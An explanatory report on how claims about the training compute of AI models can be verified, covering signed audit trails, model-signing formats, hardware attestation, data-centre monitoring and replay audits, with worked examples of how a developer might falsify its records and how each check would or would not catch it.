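Listing each kind of compute on a separate line lets readers who follow different counting rules work out their own totals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* also recommends itemised reports. The line for teacher models matters even where the law does not count them, because it is the only place D would learn that a large part of a model's ability came from another model.

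The entry on parent models helps prevent D from double-counting or omitting compute. B and C each certified only the compute they added, so D is right to add their figures to A's. If B and C had certified cumulative totals, 9.5×10²⁴ and 1.05×10²⁵, and D had added those to A's figure, the result would have been 2.8×10²⁵, nearly three times the true total. If D had mistaken C's 1×10²⁴ for a cumulative total, its count would have been too low by a factor of ten.

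The Commission measures its 30% margin from the reported estimate. It relies on the provider's best judgement that the true figure falls within the margin, and expects the provider to document its assumptions and uncertainties. The margin exists partly because some estimates are made before training ends, when nobody knows the exact figure. Read literally, it would also let a provider that has finished training a model with 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP report 9.5×10²⁴, although a provider that knew the higher figure could hardly call the lower one its best judgement.

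Error margins also add up along a chain. If A, B and C are each accurate within 30%, the total lies between 7.4×10²⁴ and 1.37×10²⁵ FLOP. If their errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and a range of about 8.0×10²⁴ to 1.30×10²⁵ is more realistic. But A and B both counted from hardware, and if both took the same utilisation figure from the same source, an error in it would skew both counts in the same direction. Even if A were accurate within 5% and the others within 30%, the range would be 9.4×10²⁴ to 1.17×10²⁵, and D still could not tell whether the model is above 10²⁵. D could be sure that it is only if all three companies were accurate to within about 4.8%, roughly a sixth of the error that the Commission allows.

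## How can a signed record be tied to one model?

The inputs in A's compute entry, such as the number of chips and the utilisation, come from records that A kept during training. A relying party needs to know that those records belong to the model with digest 7c1e…09af and that A has not edited them since. A can show both with ordinary cryptography if it computes and signs digests at each stage of the work.

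### From the training data to the released weights

A's run lasted 50 days and ended shortly before A signed its certificate on 2 March 2026. An audit trail for the run could consist of five signed records:

| Record | Date | Contents | Record it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 January | One digest covering all training documents | None |
| Code and configuration | 6 January | Digests of the training program, its settings and the software environment | Data |
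| Training log | 25 February | Digest of the log of steps, tokens and chips in use | Code and configuration |
| Weights | 26 February | 7c1e…09af | Training log |
| Certificate | 2 March | 8×10²⁴ FLOP and A's other claims | Weights |

Each record after the first contains the digest of the one it cites, so A can't replace a record without replacing all the later ones. B received A's weights, so it can hash them, compare the result with the weights record, and follow the links back to January, checking the signature on each record. D has only C's version, so it can check A's signatures and links but has to trust that B compared A's weights with the record.

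If A edited its training log in April to show 30 days of training, the log would no longer match the digest that A signed on 25 February. An auditor with access to the log would notice the mismatch, but D would not because it never sees the log.

The data record has to cover millions of documents with one digest. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal submitted to an internet standards body, uses a Merkle tree for this. The developer hashes every document, hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest is left. Changing any document changes that last digest. If a publisher asks whether A trained on a book, A can prove that the book is in the tree by supplying a short list of neighbouring digests, at most 24 for the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, without revealing anything else in the corpus. Proving that a book is absent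 is harder, because A would have to disclose the digest of every document, and even then a copy of the book with one comma changed would go undetected because its digest would be different.

Sharif's chain links the data directly to the weights, with no record for code or training logs, and then links the weights to compressed copies, deployments and individual outputs. It includes the number of parameters and of tokens in the corpus, from which a reader could estimate the compute, but only by assuming that the developer made one pass through the data. The proposal was one person's submission, not an agreed standard, and this version expired on 2 October 2026, as Internet-Drafts do after six months.

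The prototype platform by Vandendriessche and colleagues covers the middle of the trail, because the record it signs also includes the training settings and logs. Anyone with that record can submit a file to the platform to check whether the record lists it. Recording took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on a single consumer graphics card, so the timing is weak evidence for a model of A's size, though hashing time depends on file size rather than training length. The platform can't yet link one model's record to the next, so it couldn't produce the chain from A to C.

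### What the existing formats add

A could build most of this trail from formats that already exist. The simplest covers only the model's release. A language model usually comes as many files, including the weights in several parts and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Under the model-signing specification of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, the publisher lists every file with its digest and signs the list, so a verifier can detect a swapped tokenizer even if the rest of the model is unchanged. A compute figure could go in the format's optional section for extra information, but OpenSSF describes support for custom fields as still to come.

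The signature identifies the publisher, who may not be the developer. For example, *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a "signed" badge on Nvidia's catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Nvidia's signature confirms that Nvidia published those files, but it is not evidence of how Meta made them.

Two frameworks from software engineering, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), are used to record how a file was made. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its digest and attaches a signed claim to it. SLSA defines such a claim for software builds, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists its contents: who ran the build, the instructions and parameters, and the digests of all inputs. Training fits the same pattern, with data and code as the inputs and weights as the output.

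SLSA also grades the system that does the building. At Level 2, a hosted service signs the statement. At Level 3, the service must also prevent one build from affecting another and keep the signing key out of reach of the code it runs. In May 2026, intruders got their own code into the release process of TanStack, a family of web-programming packages, and published 84 malicious package files. Each came with a valid signed statement that gave the correct source and release procedure, because the intruders had used the project's real signing identity. SLSA's maintainers argue that a Level 3 service would have prevented the attack (SLSA, 2026). They are defending their own scheme, but they give a specific reason, which is that the intruders needed one build to contaminate files that another build reused, and Level 3 forbids that. They also concede that the statements were accurate, since the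 service had correctly recorded what ran on it, even though the project had not intended it to run. Similarly, if somebody tampered with A's data on its way into the training cluster, A's signed record could still show the right cluster and the right program.

A bill of materials is an inventory of components in a standard, machine-readable form. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for software, now have fields for models and datasets. With a shared format, D's software could read the certificates from A, B and C without anyone translating them. But the fields hold whatever the author enters. In a sample CycloneDX file in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials* (2026), the entry for a cancer-prediction model has a SHA-256 digest of the model, but the field for training data contains only a name and a reference number. A reader could check that they had the right model but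 not the right dataset. Tools can also produce these inventories after training. ALOHA, which Vandendriessche and colleagues review, compiles them from the descriptions that developers upload to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It can't detect a description that doesn't match the training.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), better known for signed photographs, defines a signed record called a Content Credential. It lists the "ingredients" of a file, each of which can have its own credential. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies this to models. A fine-tuned model's ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning data, so B's credential would list A's model and the court judgments, and C's would list B's model and the customer-service dialogues. C2PA also suggests a credential for each checkpoint, a copy of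 the weights saved partway through training, so that people can trace several releases back to a shared ancestor. The guidance doesn't cover the amount of compute used in training.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, records who signed and when. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived key, and signs with it. Sigstore then enters the signature in a public transparency log called Rekor. To verify a model, the user tells the software which account should have signed it, as in the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. B would still need another way to find out which account is A's.

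### Who signs models, and who checks

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, on what it calls an experiment in making signing easier. DigiCert (2026), which sells digital certificates, announced a model-signing product in April 2026, but customers could only sign up for a preview.

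Figures for whole registries are older. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured how much of what people uploaded in 2023 had a signature, and how many of those signatures were valid:

| Registry | Contents | Signed | Valid, of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Software containers | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
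| Hugging Face | AI models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million uploads were signed, and 296 of those had a valid signature. The site doesn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on its own display and couldn't find out why the other signatures failed. These figures predate OpenSSF's format, and the share for models may be higher now. Signing is common only on Maven Central, the only one of the four that requires it. If model certificates stay voluntary, B and D should probably expect signing rates closer to those of the other three.

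Few users check the signatures that do exist. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that run models still check them by hand when downloading. One exception is a Sigstore add-on distributed by Red Hat, which verifies a model's signature before a server loads it, but only for workloads that the operator has labelled for checking.

Many people also run a compressed copy of a model, which has a different digest from the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the copy exactly from the original weights, and only 19 stated which release of the compression software the publisher had used. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files bit for bit after working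 out two undisclosed settings, so the obstacle was mostly missing information. They add that signing the compressed copy proves who released it, but not that it came from the signed original.

### A gate that checks records before admitting a model

Tan and colleagues propose automating the check. Before a model enters an organisation's systems for training, fine-tuning or deployment, a program would collect its training claims and a second set of claims about the release, such as its file format, whether it contains executable code, and the results of security scans. The program would verify the signatures, scan the files, and then allow the model, block it, or quarantine it for a person to examine. They don't assume that most models will have signed records, so a model with too little evidence goes into quarantine.

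In one example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The model has no identified signer, and its file format allows hidden code to run when someone opens it. The gate quarantines the model and reports what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by repackaging the model in a safer format. If the team can also open the file in an isolated test environment and sees it make unexpected network connections, the gate blocks it.

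None of this has a measured success rate yet. The planned evaluation would run the gate against a compromised software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with hidden backdoors. It would measure how many steps of each attack trigger at least one rule, how long the checks take, and how often they block harmless models. None of the three scenarios involves a developer who signs a false statement about its own training.

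The gate could be worse than useless against that kind of developer. Suppose D adds its own rule that quarantines any model whose certified compute, plus the 30% margin, exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The gate would quarantine C's model if A signed for the true figure of 8×10²⁴ FLOP, but admit it if A signed for 5×10²⁴ FLOP.

### When the signing key leaks

A certificate may have to last longer than the key that signed it. On Maven Central, the typical key had 1.37 years left until it expired when its owner signed with it, and D might run C's model for longer than that. An expired key is mostly an inconvenience, because the old signature still matches, but a stolen key is a bigger problem.

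Suppose a thief copies A's private key in 2029. The thief could then sign a new certificate with a different compute figure, dated 2 March 2026, and D's software would accept it. A's real certificate would also become doubtful, because nothing in it proves that A signed it before the theft. A could even falsely claim that the thief had made a genuine but embarrassing certificate.

The Internet-Draft *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own format. The receipts cover decisions made while a model is in use, such as whether to allow or block a request, not training, but the signatures work the same way. The issuer chooses the date in each receipt, so a valid signature shows only that the issuer signed a document with that date on it. If someone steals the key years later, the format offers no way to tell older genuine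 receipts from backdated forgeries. The draft leaves the solution to outside mechanisms, including append-only logs, independent witnesses and time-stamping authorities.

An independent time-stamp is the simplest of these. A sends the digest of its certificate to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns them. The authority never sees the certificate. In 2029, D can accept certificates time-stamped before the theft and reject the rest, but D needs to know roughly when the theft happened. If A can only place it between 2027 and 2029, every certificate time-stamped in that period is in doubt.

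A transparency log serves the same purpose without relying on a single authority's signature. The log's operator regularly publishes one digest computed over all the entries, usually with a Merkle tree. If the operator later removed an entry or added a backdated one, the list would no longer match the digests that outsiders had saved. The operator could still show different lists to different people, so independent witnesses need to compare what they receive. A log entry from March 2026 proves that the certificate existed by then, though A could have written it earlier.

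Sigstore reduces the risk further by using keys that expire soon after signing, so a stolen key is of little use years later. D then needs the log to check that the key was still valid when A signed. Short-lived keys don't help if the theft happens during signing, as it did at TanStack, where the intruders took the login credential while the release process was running.

Rejecting everything signed with a stolen key would be too crude a rule for certificates. Sharif's proposal uses it for the keys that sign a model's individual outputs, but those keys last only days or weeks. If the key behind A's certificate were stolen, the rule would cancel A's honest statement along with the forgeries, and B might lose the figure that keeps it from becoming a provider under EU law.

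### When the first entry is false

All of these methods protect a record only after somebody has written it. If A decides before the run to claim 5×10²⁴ FLOP, it can write a training log that shows 31 days instead of 50, hash it, sign it, and enter it in a public log on 25 February, and every check would still pass. Vandendriessche and colleagues find a similar gap in their data platform, which rejects malformed datasets but accepts a well-formed one that someone has poisoned.

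Omissions are just as hard to detect. A can build its Merkle tree from web text and licensed books, train on pirated books as well, and still prove that any document in the tree is there. It can also start from an older model's weights and enter "none" under earlier models. Chueayen likewise points out that linking receipts in a chain doesn't reveal a decision the issuer never recorded. Finding a missing entry requires a record that the issuer didn't produce, such as the cloud company's invoice for 5,000 chips over 50 days.

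The trail does make lying harder. To support a figure of 5×10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 10¹¹ parameters, A's log has to show about 8.3×10¹² tokens, not 1.33×10¹³. The settings that A signed on 6 January and the saved checkpoints have to fit that number too. If A time-stamps each record as it is made, A has to invent a consistent false account before it knows what an auditor will ask for. Without independent time-stamps, A could write all five records in one afternoon in March and date them as it liked.

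The first entry could also come from a source other than A, such as a chip or the operator of a training platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. Trust then moves from the developer to whoever controls the service, as SLSA's maintainers say of Level 3. An operator that wanted to help A could sign for 31 days as easily as A could.

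## Can hardware attest to how a model was trained?

Some chips can perform hardware attestation, which means signing a statement about the software on their machine with a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to access. A chip could then issue part of A's certificate, so D would not have to rely entirely on A's word. Researchers have used attestation to link finished models to the code and data that produced them, but only for small models on a few machines, and no chip in these prototypes counts the training FLOP.

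### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Most servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and keeps a record of the software that the machine loads. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes how that record becomes a signed report:

1. The TPM has a built-in secret key and derives from it a second key for signing reports.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software, beginning with the firmware and ending with the operating system.
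3. The TPM stores these digests in a set of registers.
4. A verifier asks for a "quote", and the TPM signs the current values in the registers.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with those that a clean copy of the software would produce.

Software can't write whatever it likes into a register. To add a digest, the TPM replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new digest together:

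**new value = hash(old value, new digest)**

If A loads a doctored training program, the register changes, and A can't restore the expected value without restarting the machine. Loading the doctored program again after a restart would change the register again.

The verifier also has to know that the signing key belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer signs a certificate for each chip's key, so the verifier can follow a chain from the manufacturer's public key to the chip's key to the report. AMD, for example, runs an online service that gives verifiers the certificates for its processors.

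A measured start-up shows what the machine loaded, but whoever controls the machine could still interfere with the program afterwards. A trusted execution environment prevents some of this. The processor isolates a program's memory, so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change it, and signs a report on the code inside. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP isolates a whole virtual machine. Developers train large models on accelerators, so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's H100 does this by protecting its own memory and encrypting the data it exchanges with the processor.

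### AICert

AICert applies start-up measurement to fine-tuning. Suppose B had used it to fine-tune A's model on court judgments. B would rent a machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and start it from a fixed software image that anyone can audit. AICert would download A's weights, the judgments and any other inputs named in B's settings file, hash them, and enter the digests in one register. After training, it would hash the new weights and enter that digest in another. The TPM would then sign all the registers together in a quote that ties B's model, b42d…e310, to A's model, 7c1e…09af, and to the judgments and software B used.

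D could check most of this automatically, because AICert's verification tool has the values the standard software should produce. It has no expected values for the base model and data B was supposed to use, so D would have to compare those digests by hand. The digest of A's weights is in A's certificate, but D would need another source for the digest of the judgments.

The report's compute figure comes from the training library. Mithril Security reasonably argues that this is more accurate than multiplying a chip's peak speed by the training time, which ignores utilisation. The TPM can show that B didn't tamper with the library, but not that the library counts the same things as the European Commission.

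Aguirre and Millet list other limits of AICert. It worked only with data publicly available online, which would rule out A's licensed books. It could not detect poisoned data, and nobody had yet tested its robustness. They planned to add Azure's isolated accelerators next. D would also have to trust Microsoft, which, as the cloud provider, verifies the key that signs the quote. Mithril Security calls the result "irrefutable proof of model provenance", which is too strong given these limits.

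### Laminator and VerifiableFL

*Laminator* uses a chip to sign individual entries on a model card, the description that developers publish alongside a model. The training script runs inside an SGX enclave, an isolated area of an Intel processor's memory, and the enclave signs digests of the finished model, its architecture and its data. Other enclaves sign the model's test accuracy, the proportions of different groups in the training data, or the fact that a particular model gave a particular answer. A verifier can combine these with ordinary certificates, for instance from an organisation that vouches for a dataset.

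The design lets a developer attest to anything that a Python script can measure. The tests covered only six small models, with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters, which classified census records, faces and film reviews. All training ran on a processor without accelerators, and the slowest run took about 59 hours for a model with only two million parameters.

In *Laminator*, signing took 15 to 31 milliseconds regardless of the length of training. The total overhead was at most 0.32%, and 0.01% or less on the two larger datasets. But these percentages exclude the overhead of the enclave itself, because the baseline was training that already ran inside one.

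Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) argue in *VerifiableFL* against relying on a single report from the start of training. Such a report shows that the right program was in place when training began, but a participant could later skip a step or change the data. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft from a working group on isolated computing, similarly describes attestation at launch as well established, while continuous attestation during a run "remains largely undefined".

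VerifiableFL is a system for federated learning, in which several data owners, such as banks, train one model without pooling their data. In each round, every participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a coordinator, which combines them and sends back the new model. VerifiableFL runs each step in an isolated environment and signs a record of the step's inputs, code and outputs. An auditor joins the records into a graph by matching one step's output to the next step's input. The auditor can detect a missing step from the gap it leaves in the graph, and a modified program because its digest, a hash of its code, doesn't match the expected one.

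Guo and colleagues also designed VerifiableFL to work even if secrets leak. Attackers have repeatedly extracted data from isolated memory by indirect means, such as observing how a processor behaves while it handles that data. An attacker who extracts a signing key this way can forge reports. The researchers therefore assume that the machine's owner can read everything in the environment, and they keep the signing key in a separate security processor. Commercial chips don't yet support the full design, so the prototype used a virtual TPM (a software version of the chip) on AMD hardware, with slightly weaker security.

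| | AICert | Laminator | VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | TPM, on Azure | Intel SGX, no accelerators | AMD SEV-SNP with a virtual TPM, and H100s for some models |
| What the chip signs | Start-up software, input files, output weights | Digests of the model, architecture and data | Inputs, code and outputs of each step |
| Largest model tested | Not reported | 14.7 million parameters | 124 million parameters |
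| Slowdown | Not reported | At most 0.32% | 5–11% |
| Compared with | No comparison | Training already inside an enclave | Unprotected training |

The slowdown figures for Laminator and VerifiableFL therefore measure different things. Running the same federated training in ordinary isolated machines, without step-by-step records, slowed it by 1–7%. The records and the extra communication account for the rest of VerifiableFL's overhead.

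Creating the records should take a manageable amount of time for bigger models. Signing took about 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte took 0.69 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, A's weights would fill about 200 gigabytes, which one such machine could hash in a little over two minutes. For a simulated run with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, an ordinary machine verified every signature and built the graph in 19 seconds.

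But A's model has about 800 times as many parameters as the largest one in these tests, and VerifiableFL's tests used at most four training machines. VerifiableFL's participants exchange updates once per round, whereas the machines in A's cluster would exchange data many times a minute, so the slowdown could be quite different.

### Products and standards

EQTY Lab, a start-up, sells a system called Verifiable Compute that issues certificates for steps in an AI project. Morrison had left a US government job regulating health technology to join the company when she gave the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*. She says the certificates cover the data, the code, where it ran and who ran it. In her example of a medical-imaging model, an auditor could confirm that the work ran on Intel and Nvidia chips in North Carolina, and check the benchmark results without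 repeating the work or seeing the underlying data.

Morrison puts the overhead at 10% of the compute. She doesn't give the job size or the baseline, so her figure can't be compared with those in the table. All of these are the company's own claims. If they are accurate, Verifiable Compute could supply much of the lineage and data part of B's certificate, but Morrison doesn't mention a FLOP count.

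TRACE, a specification published in June 2026, covers running systems, not training. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of the specification. The foundation's statement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition.

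TRACE is mainly for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The example record in *TRACE v0.1* has entries for the digest of the model's weights, the type of chip, the policy that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the number of tool calls, but none for training compute or training data. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, notes that a record doesn't prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

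D could still use TRACE alongside C's certificate. If D's own servers produced a record with the digest 15f8…6ac7, D could show its customers that it was running the model C had certified. The record would not be further evidence for A's 8×10²⁴ FLOP.

### Attesting a run on 5,000 chips

If each of A's machines held eight chips, its run would have used 625 machines. Each machine would have to attest to its software at the start and after every repair or replacement. The machines would also have to protect the traffic between them, because an attacker could alter the partial results it carries. Each would then have to report its share of the operations, using the same counting rules.

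Proving that A left nothing out is harder. If all 5,000 chips sign valid reports, D knows that at least 5,000 chips took part. But if A attests only 3,125 of them and claims 5×10²⁴ FLOP, those 3,125 reports are still genuine, and D can't tell from them whether other chips took part.

VerifiableFL's graph suggests a way around this. D needs an unbroken series of records from the random starting weights to 7c1e…09af, but doesn't need to know how many chips A owns. If unattested chips contributed to the weights, their contribution would appear as an input that no recorded step produced. If A dropped the records of the first 19 days to make a 50-day run look like 31 days, the series would begin with partly trained weights of unknown origin.

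For this to work, the attested program would have to generate the random starting weights itself. Otherwise A could supply the weights of an old model and claim they were random. Someone would also have to review the program to confirm that it does what A says.

Even a complete series would cover only the compute that updated the weights. It would identify the training data by a digest, which doesn't record how the data was made. In the earlier example, in which A generated private synthetic text using 6×10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission would count that compute towards the 10²⁵ threshold. If A generated the text on other machines, the records would show only that A had used a certain dataset. A could attest to those machines too, but if it didn't, D couldn't tell from the records that anything was missing. To rule out such omissions, an outsider would have to know what all of A's chips were doing.

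### Watching the data centre from outside

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to check how a model was trained under an agreement between rival states, neither of which would trust the other's chips. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes.

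The system would collect evidence outside the AI chips. Inspectors would install network taps, devices that copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. The taps would hash the traffic and send only the digests to the verifier, while the data centre's owner kept the traffic. Later, the verifier would pick digests at random, and the owner would have to load the matching data into a sealed computing facility on site. Computers there would check the data against the digests and rerun the work it describes. The verifier would learn only whether the results matched.

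Optical splitters would send both sides a copy of whatever the taps transmit, so the owner could check that the taps sent only digests. Cankaya chose splitters because they are little more than fused glass, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.

A job that ran entirely inside the group of servers might leave little trace in the group's outside traffic. To detect such jobs, Cankaya proposes an optional memory challenge. The verifier fills all of a server's spare memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces under a time limit. If the owner has deleted some of the data to make room for a hidden job, the server can't answer in time. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a network probe can determine whether an answer came from one server's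 memory or its neighbour's.

Guards, cameras and random inspections would prevent the owner from routing cables around the taps. Sensors would monitor for radio or acoustic signals that could carry data out of the building. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%.

Training is harder to monitor this way than ordinary use of a model. A group of a few hundred chips can answer customers' questions by itself, and the traffic at its edge is mostly text. In a training run like A's, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of numerical data. Either the monitored area would have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle much faster internal connections. Engineers are still testing whether taps can do that.

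The taps also cover only the buildings where inspectors have installed them. A would have to declare every data centre it used, and somebody would have to look for undeclared ones. States might accept that in a treaty, but D can't ask for it when it buys a model from C. The cloud company's invoice is a weaker substitute, since it doesn't cover chips A owned or rented elsewhere.

Cankaya doubts that a compute total is worth this much effort, because it is weak evidence of whether a state is secretly developing or using a forbidden model. The system would therefore identify individual jobs. D's problem is narrower, because a legal threshold depends on the total. But the same evidence could support a total if the verifier could match all monitored traffic to declared jobs.

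### What D would have to trust

With hardware attestation, D relies less on A and more on other parties:

- **The chip maker.** It certifies the keys, so it could certify a fake one, or its government could force it to. Cankaya rejects chips as the basis of a treaty partly for this reason, and points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust. They succeeded only with extremely simple chips.
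- **The firmware.** A flaw in the low-level software that isolates memory or signs reports can undermine every report from that version, even if the training code is perfect.
- **Whoever has physical access.** Guo and colleagues assume that nobody will physically extract keys from the security processor, because it takes too much money and expertise.

The last assumption is the weakest for a certificate of compute. A owns its machines or controls physical access to them, and it would benefit from a false report. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this kind. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether someone has already extracted the key from the hardware. If A rented its machines from a cloud provider, it would have no physical access to them, and D would have to worry only about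 the two colluding.

These attacks cause more trouble for a certificate meant to last than for a running service. When researchers find a flaw, the manufacturer can update the firmware and stop certifying the old version, and the service's operator can attest again within minutes. A can't attest again to a training run that ended in February 2026 without training the model again. If somebody published a practical attack on A's chips in 2029, D would have to decide whether to still trust the old report. D should also keep its own copies of the manufacturer's certificates, in case the manufacturer stops supplying them.

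An independent time-stamp helps if the attack was impossible before 2029, but not if A extracted a key from its own hardware before the run, because the false report would have been time-stamped on the day A made it.

A might not need many stolen keys. In a system like VerifiableFL, one machine combines the updates from all the others, and A could use that machine's key to sign a record that lists genuine updates as the inputs and the weights from day 19 as the output. Every digest would match, and the missing 19 days would look like a single round, because a digest doesn't show how much the weights changed. To expose the false record, an auditor would have to repeat that round.

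## Can an auditor check a training run by repeating parts of it?

An auditor who has A's data, code and saved weights can run a replay audit, which means repeating some of the training steps and checking whether they produce the weights A recorded. This tests whether the recorded work would have produced the model, which signatures and digests can't show, and it can take far less compute than a second training run. Researchers have tried versions of it on models of up to about two billion parameters, a fiftieth of the size of A's.

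Suppose A's 50-day run had a million steps, each lasting about 4.3 seconds and covering 13.3 million tokens. During the run, A saves checkpoints and publishes commitments to them and to the order in which it used the data. The auditor chooses steps at random only after A has published these commitments, because if A knew the choice in advance, it could compute those steps correctly and fabricate the rest. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the checkpoint from just before it, runs the step on the batch that A recorded, and compares the result with A's next checkpoint.

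### The odds of catching a false step

A step is false if the recorded batch and settings would not have produced the recorded weights. Suppose the auditor replays each step with probability p, and a false step always fails when replayed. One false step then escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. This gives:

**chance of catching at least one false step = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

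| Share of steps replayed | 1 false step | 50 false steps | 500 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 92.3% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of catching a false step depends on the number of false steps, not on their share of the run. If 500 of A's million steps are false, that is only 0.05%, but an auditor who replays 1% of the run will almost certainly hit one. The compute needed to replay 1% grows with the run. For A, it is 8×10²² FLOP, or 12 hours on the same 5,000 chips.

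Storage is a bigger obstacle. At about 200 gigabytes each, checkpoints for every step would take 200 million gigabytes. Many schemes therefore save checkpoints only occasionally, and the auditor replays the whole segment between two of them. In that case k counts false segments. If A put 500 false steps into one segment, an auditor who replayed 1% of the segments would find them only 1% of the time.

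The formula also assumes that a lie shows up as false steps. Suppose A signs for 5×10²⁴ FLOP and so has to hide 375,000 of its million steps, about 19 days of work. It could do this in several ways:

- **Spread the work out.** A trains on more tokens in each step than it records. Nearly every step is false, and the auditor catches A almost at once.
- **Cut out the middle.** A deletes 19 consecutive days from the record. Only one step is false, the one where the weights jump across the gap, and a 1% replay catches it 1% of the time.
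- **Start late.** A presents its weights from day 19 as the random starting point. No step is false, and replay alone finds nothing.

### From proof-of-learning to tests of the data

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the replay audit for a different purpose, to let a developer show that it, and not a thief, had trained a model. The developer keeps intermediate weights, a list of the data used to produce each set, signatures of that data, and the training settings. The verifier replays the intervals where the weights changed most, which is a good way to find training that was deleted from the record. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded one.

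According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers showed that a cheat could produce false records for the early versions with little computation, and some of them argued that a proper fix would need a better understanding of how training works. More recent schemes choose steps differently. *ReplayAudit* (2026), designed for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model, groups steps by measurements logged during training and draws at random from each group.

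A compute certificate also has to guard against a developer hiding a run, who is a more capable cheat than a thief. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that this developer has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on a false one. Shavit's plan, meant for governments, therefore starts from evidence on the chips. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would save a digest of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would later read the digests from a sample of chips and ask the developer for the training record that leads to those weights. They would replay parts of the record in a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, to keep the developer's data private.

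Shavit also proposed a rule to stop developers from starting a reported run with weights they have already trained. The developer must generate its starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known random generator, so that an inspector can regenerate them. Without this rule, a developer could also report one long run as several short ones.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) compute the seed from the digests of the training data. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If A changed one character in its dataset afterwards, the seed would change, and A's real checkpoints would no longer match the data order that the new seed produces.

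They also found a test that needs no replay. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. A verifier can therefore run a sample of each segment's data through the nearby checkpoints and check whether the advantage appears where the developer says it should. The effect appeared in a 124-million-parameter model they trained and in published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. Sampling 1% of the data used 1.3% of the original training compute. For A's run, that would be about 10²³ FLOP.

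This test would help find the deleted 19 days. In a simulated version of that attack, the weights moved unusually far at the join, and the model's memory of earlier data stopped abruptly there. When Choi and colleagues tried to hide the jump by inserting invented checkpoints, those checkpoints failed the test because training had not produced them.

The test is much better at catching exaggeration than concealment. If A claimed data it had never used, the model would not have memorized it. But A is hiding extra training, and a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues rely on replay to catch hidden training, and concede that it would miss a modest addition to a few segments. Their rule on data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model generates it.

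### Why two chips get different weights

Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. In a 32-bit format, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 differ in the last binary digit. Chips split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of chip split them differently. Over many steps, these small differences add up.

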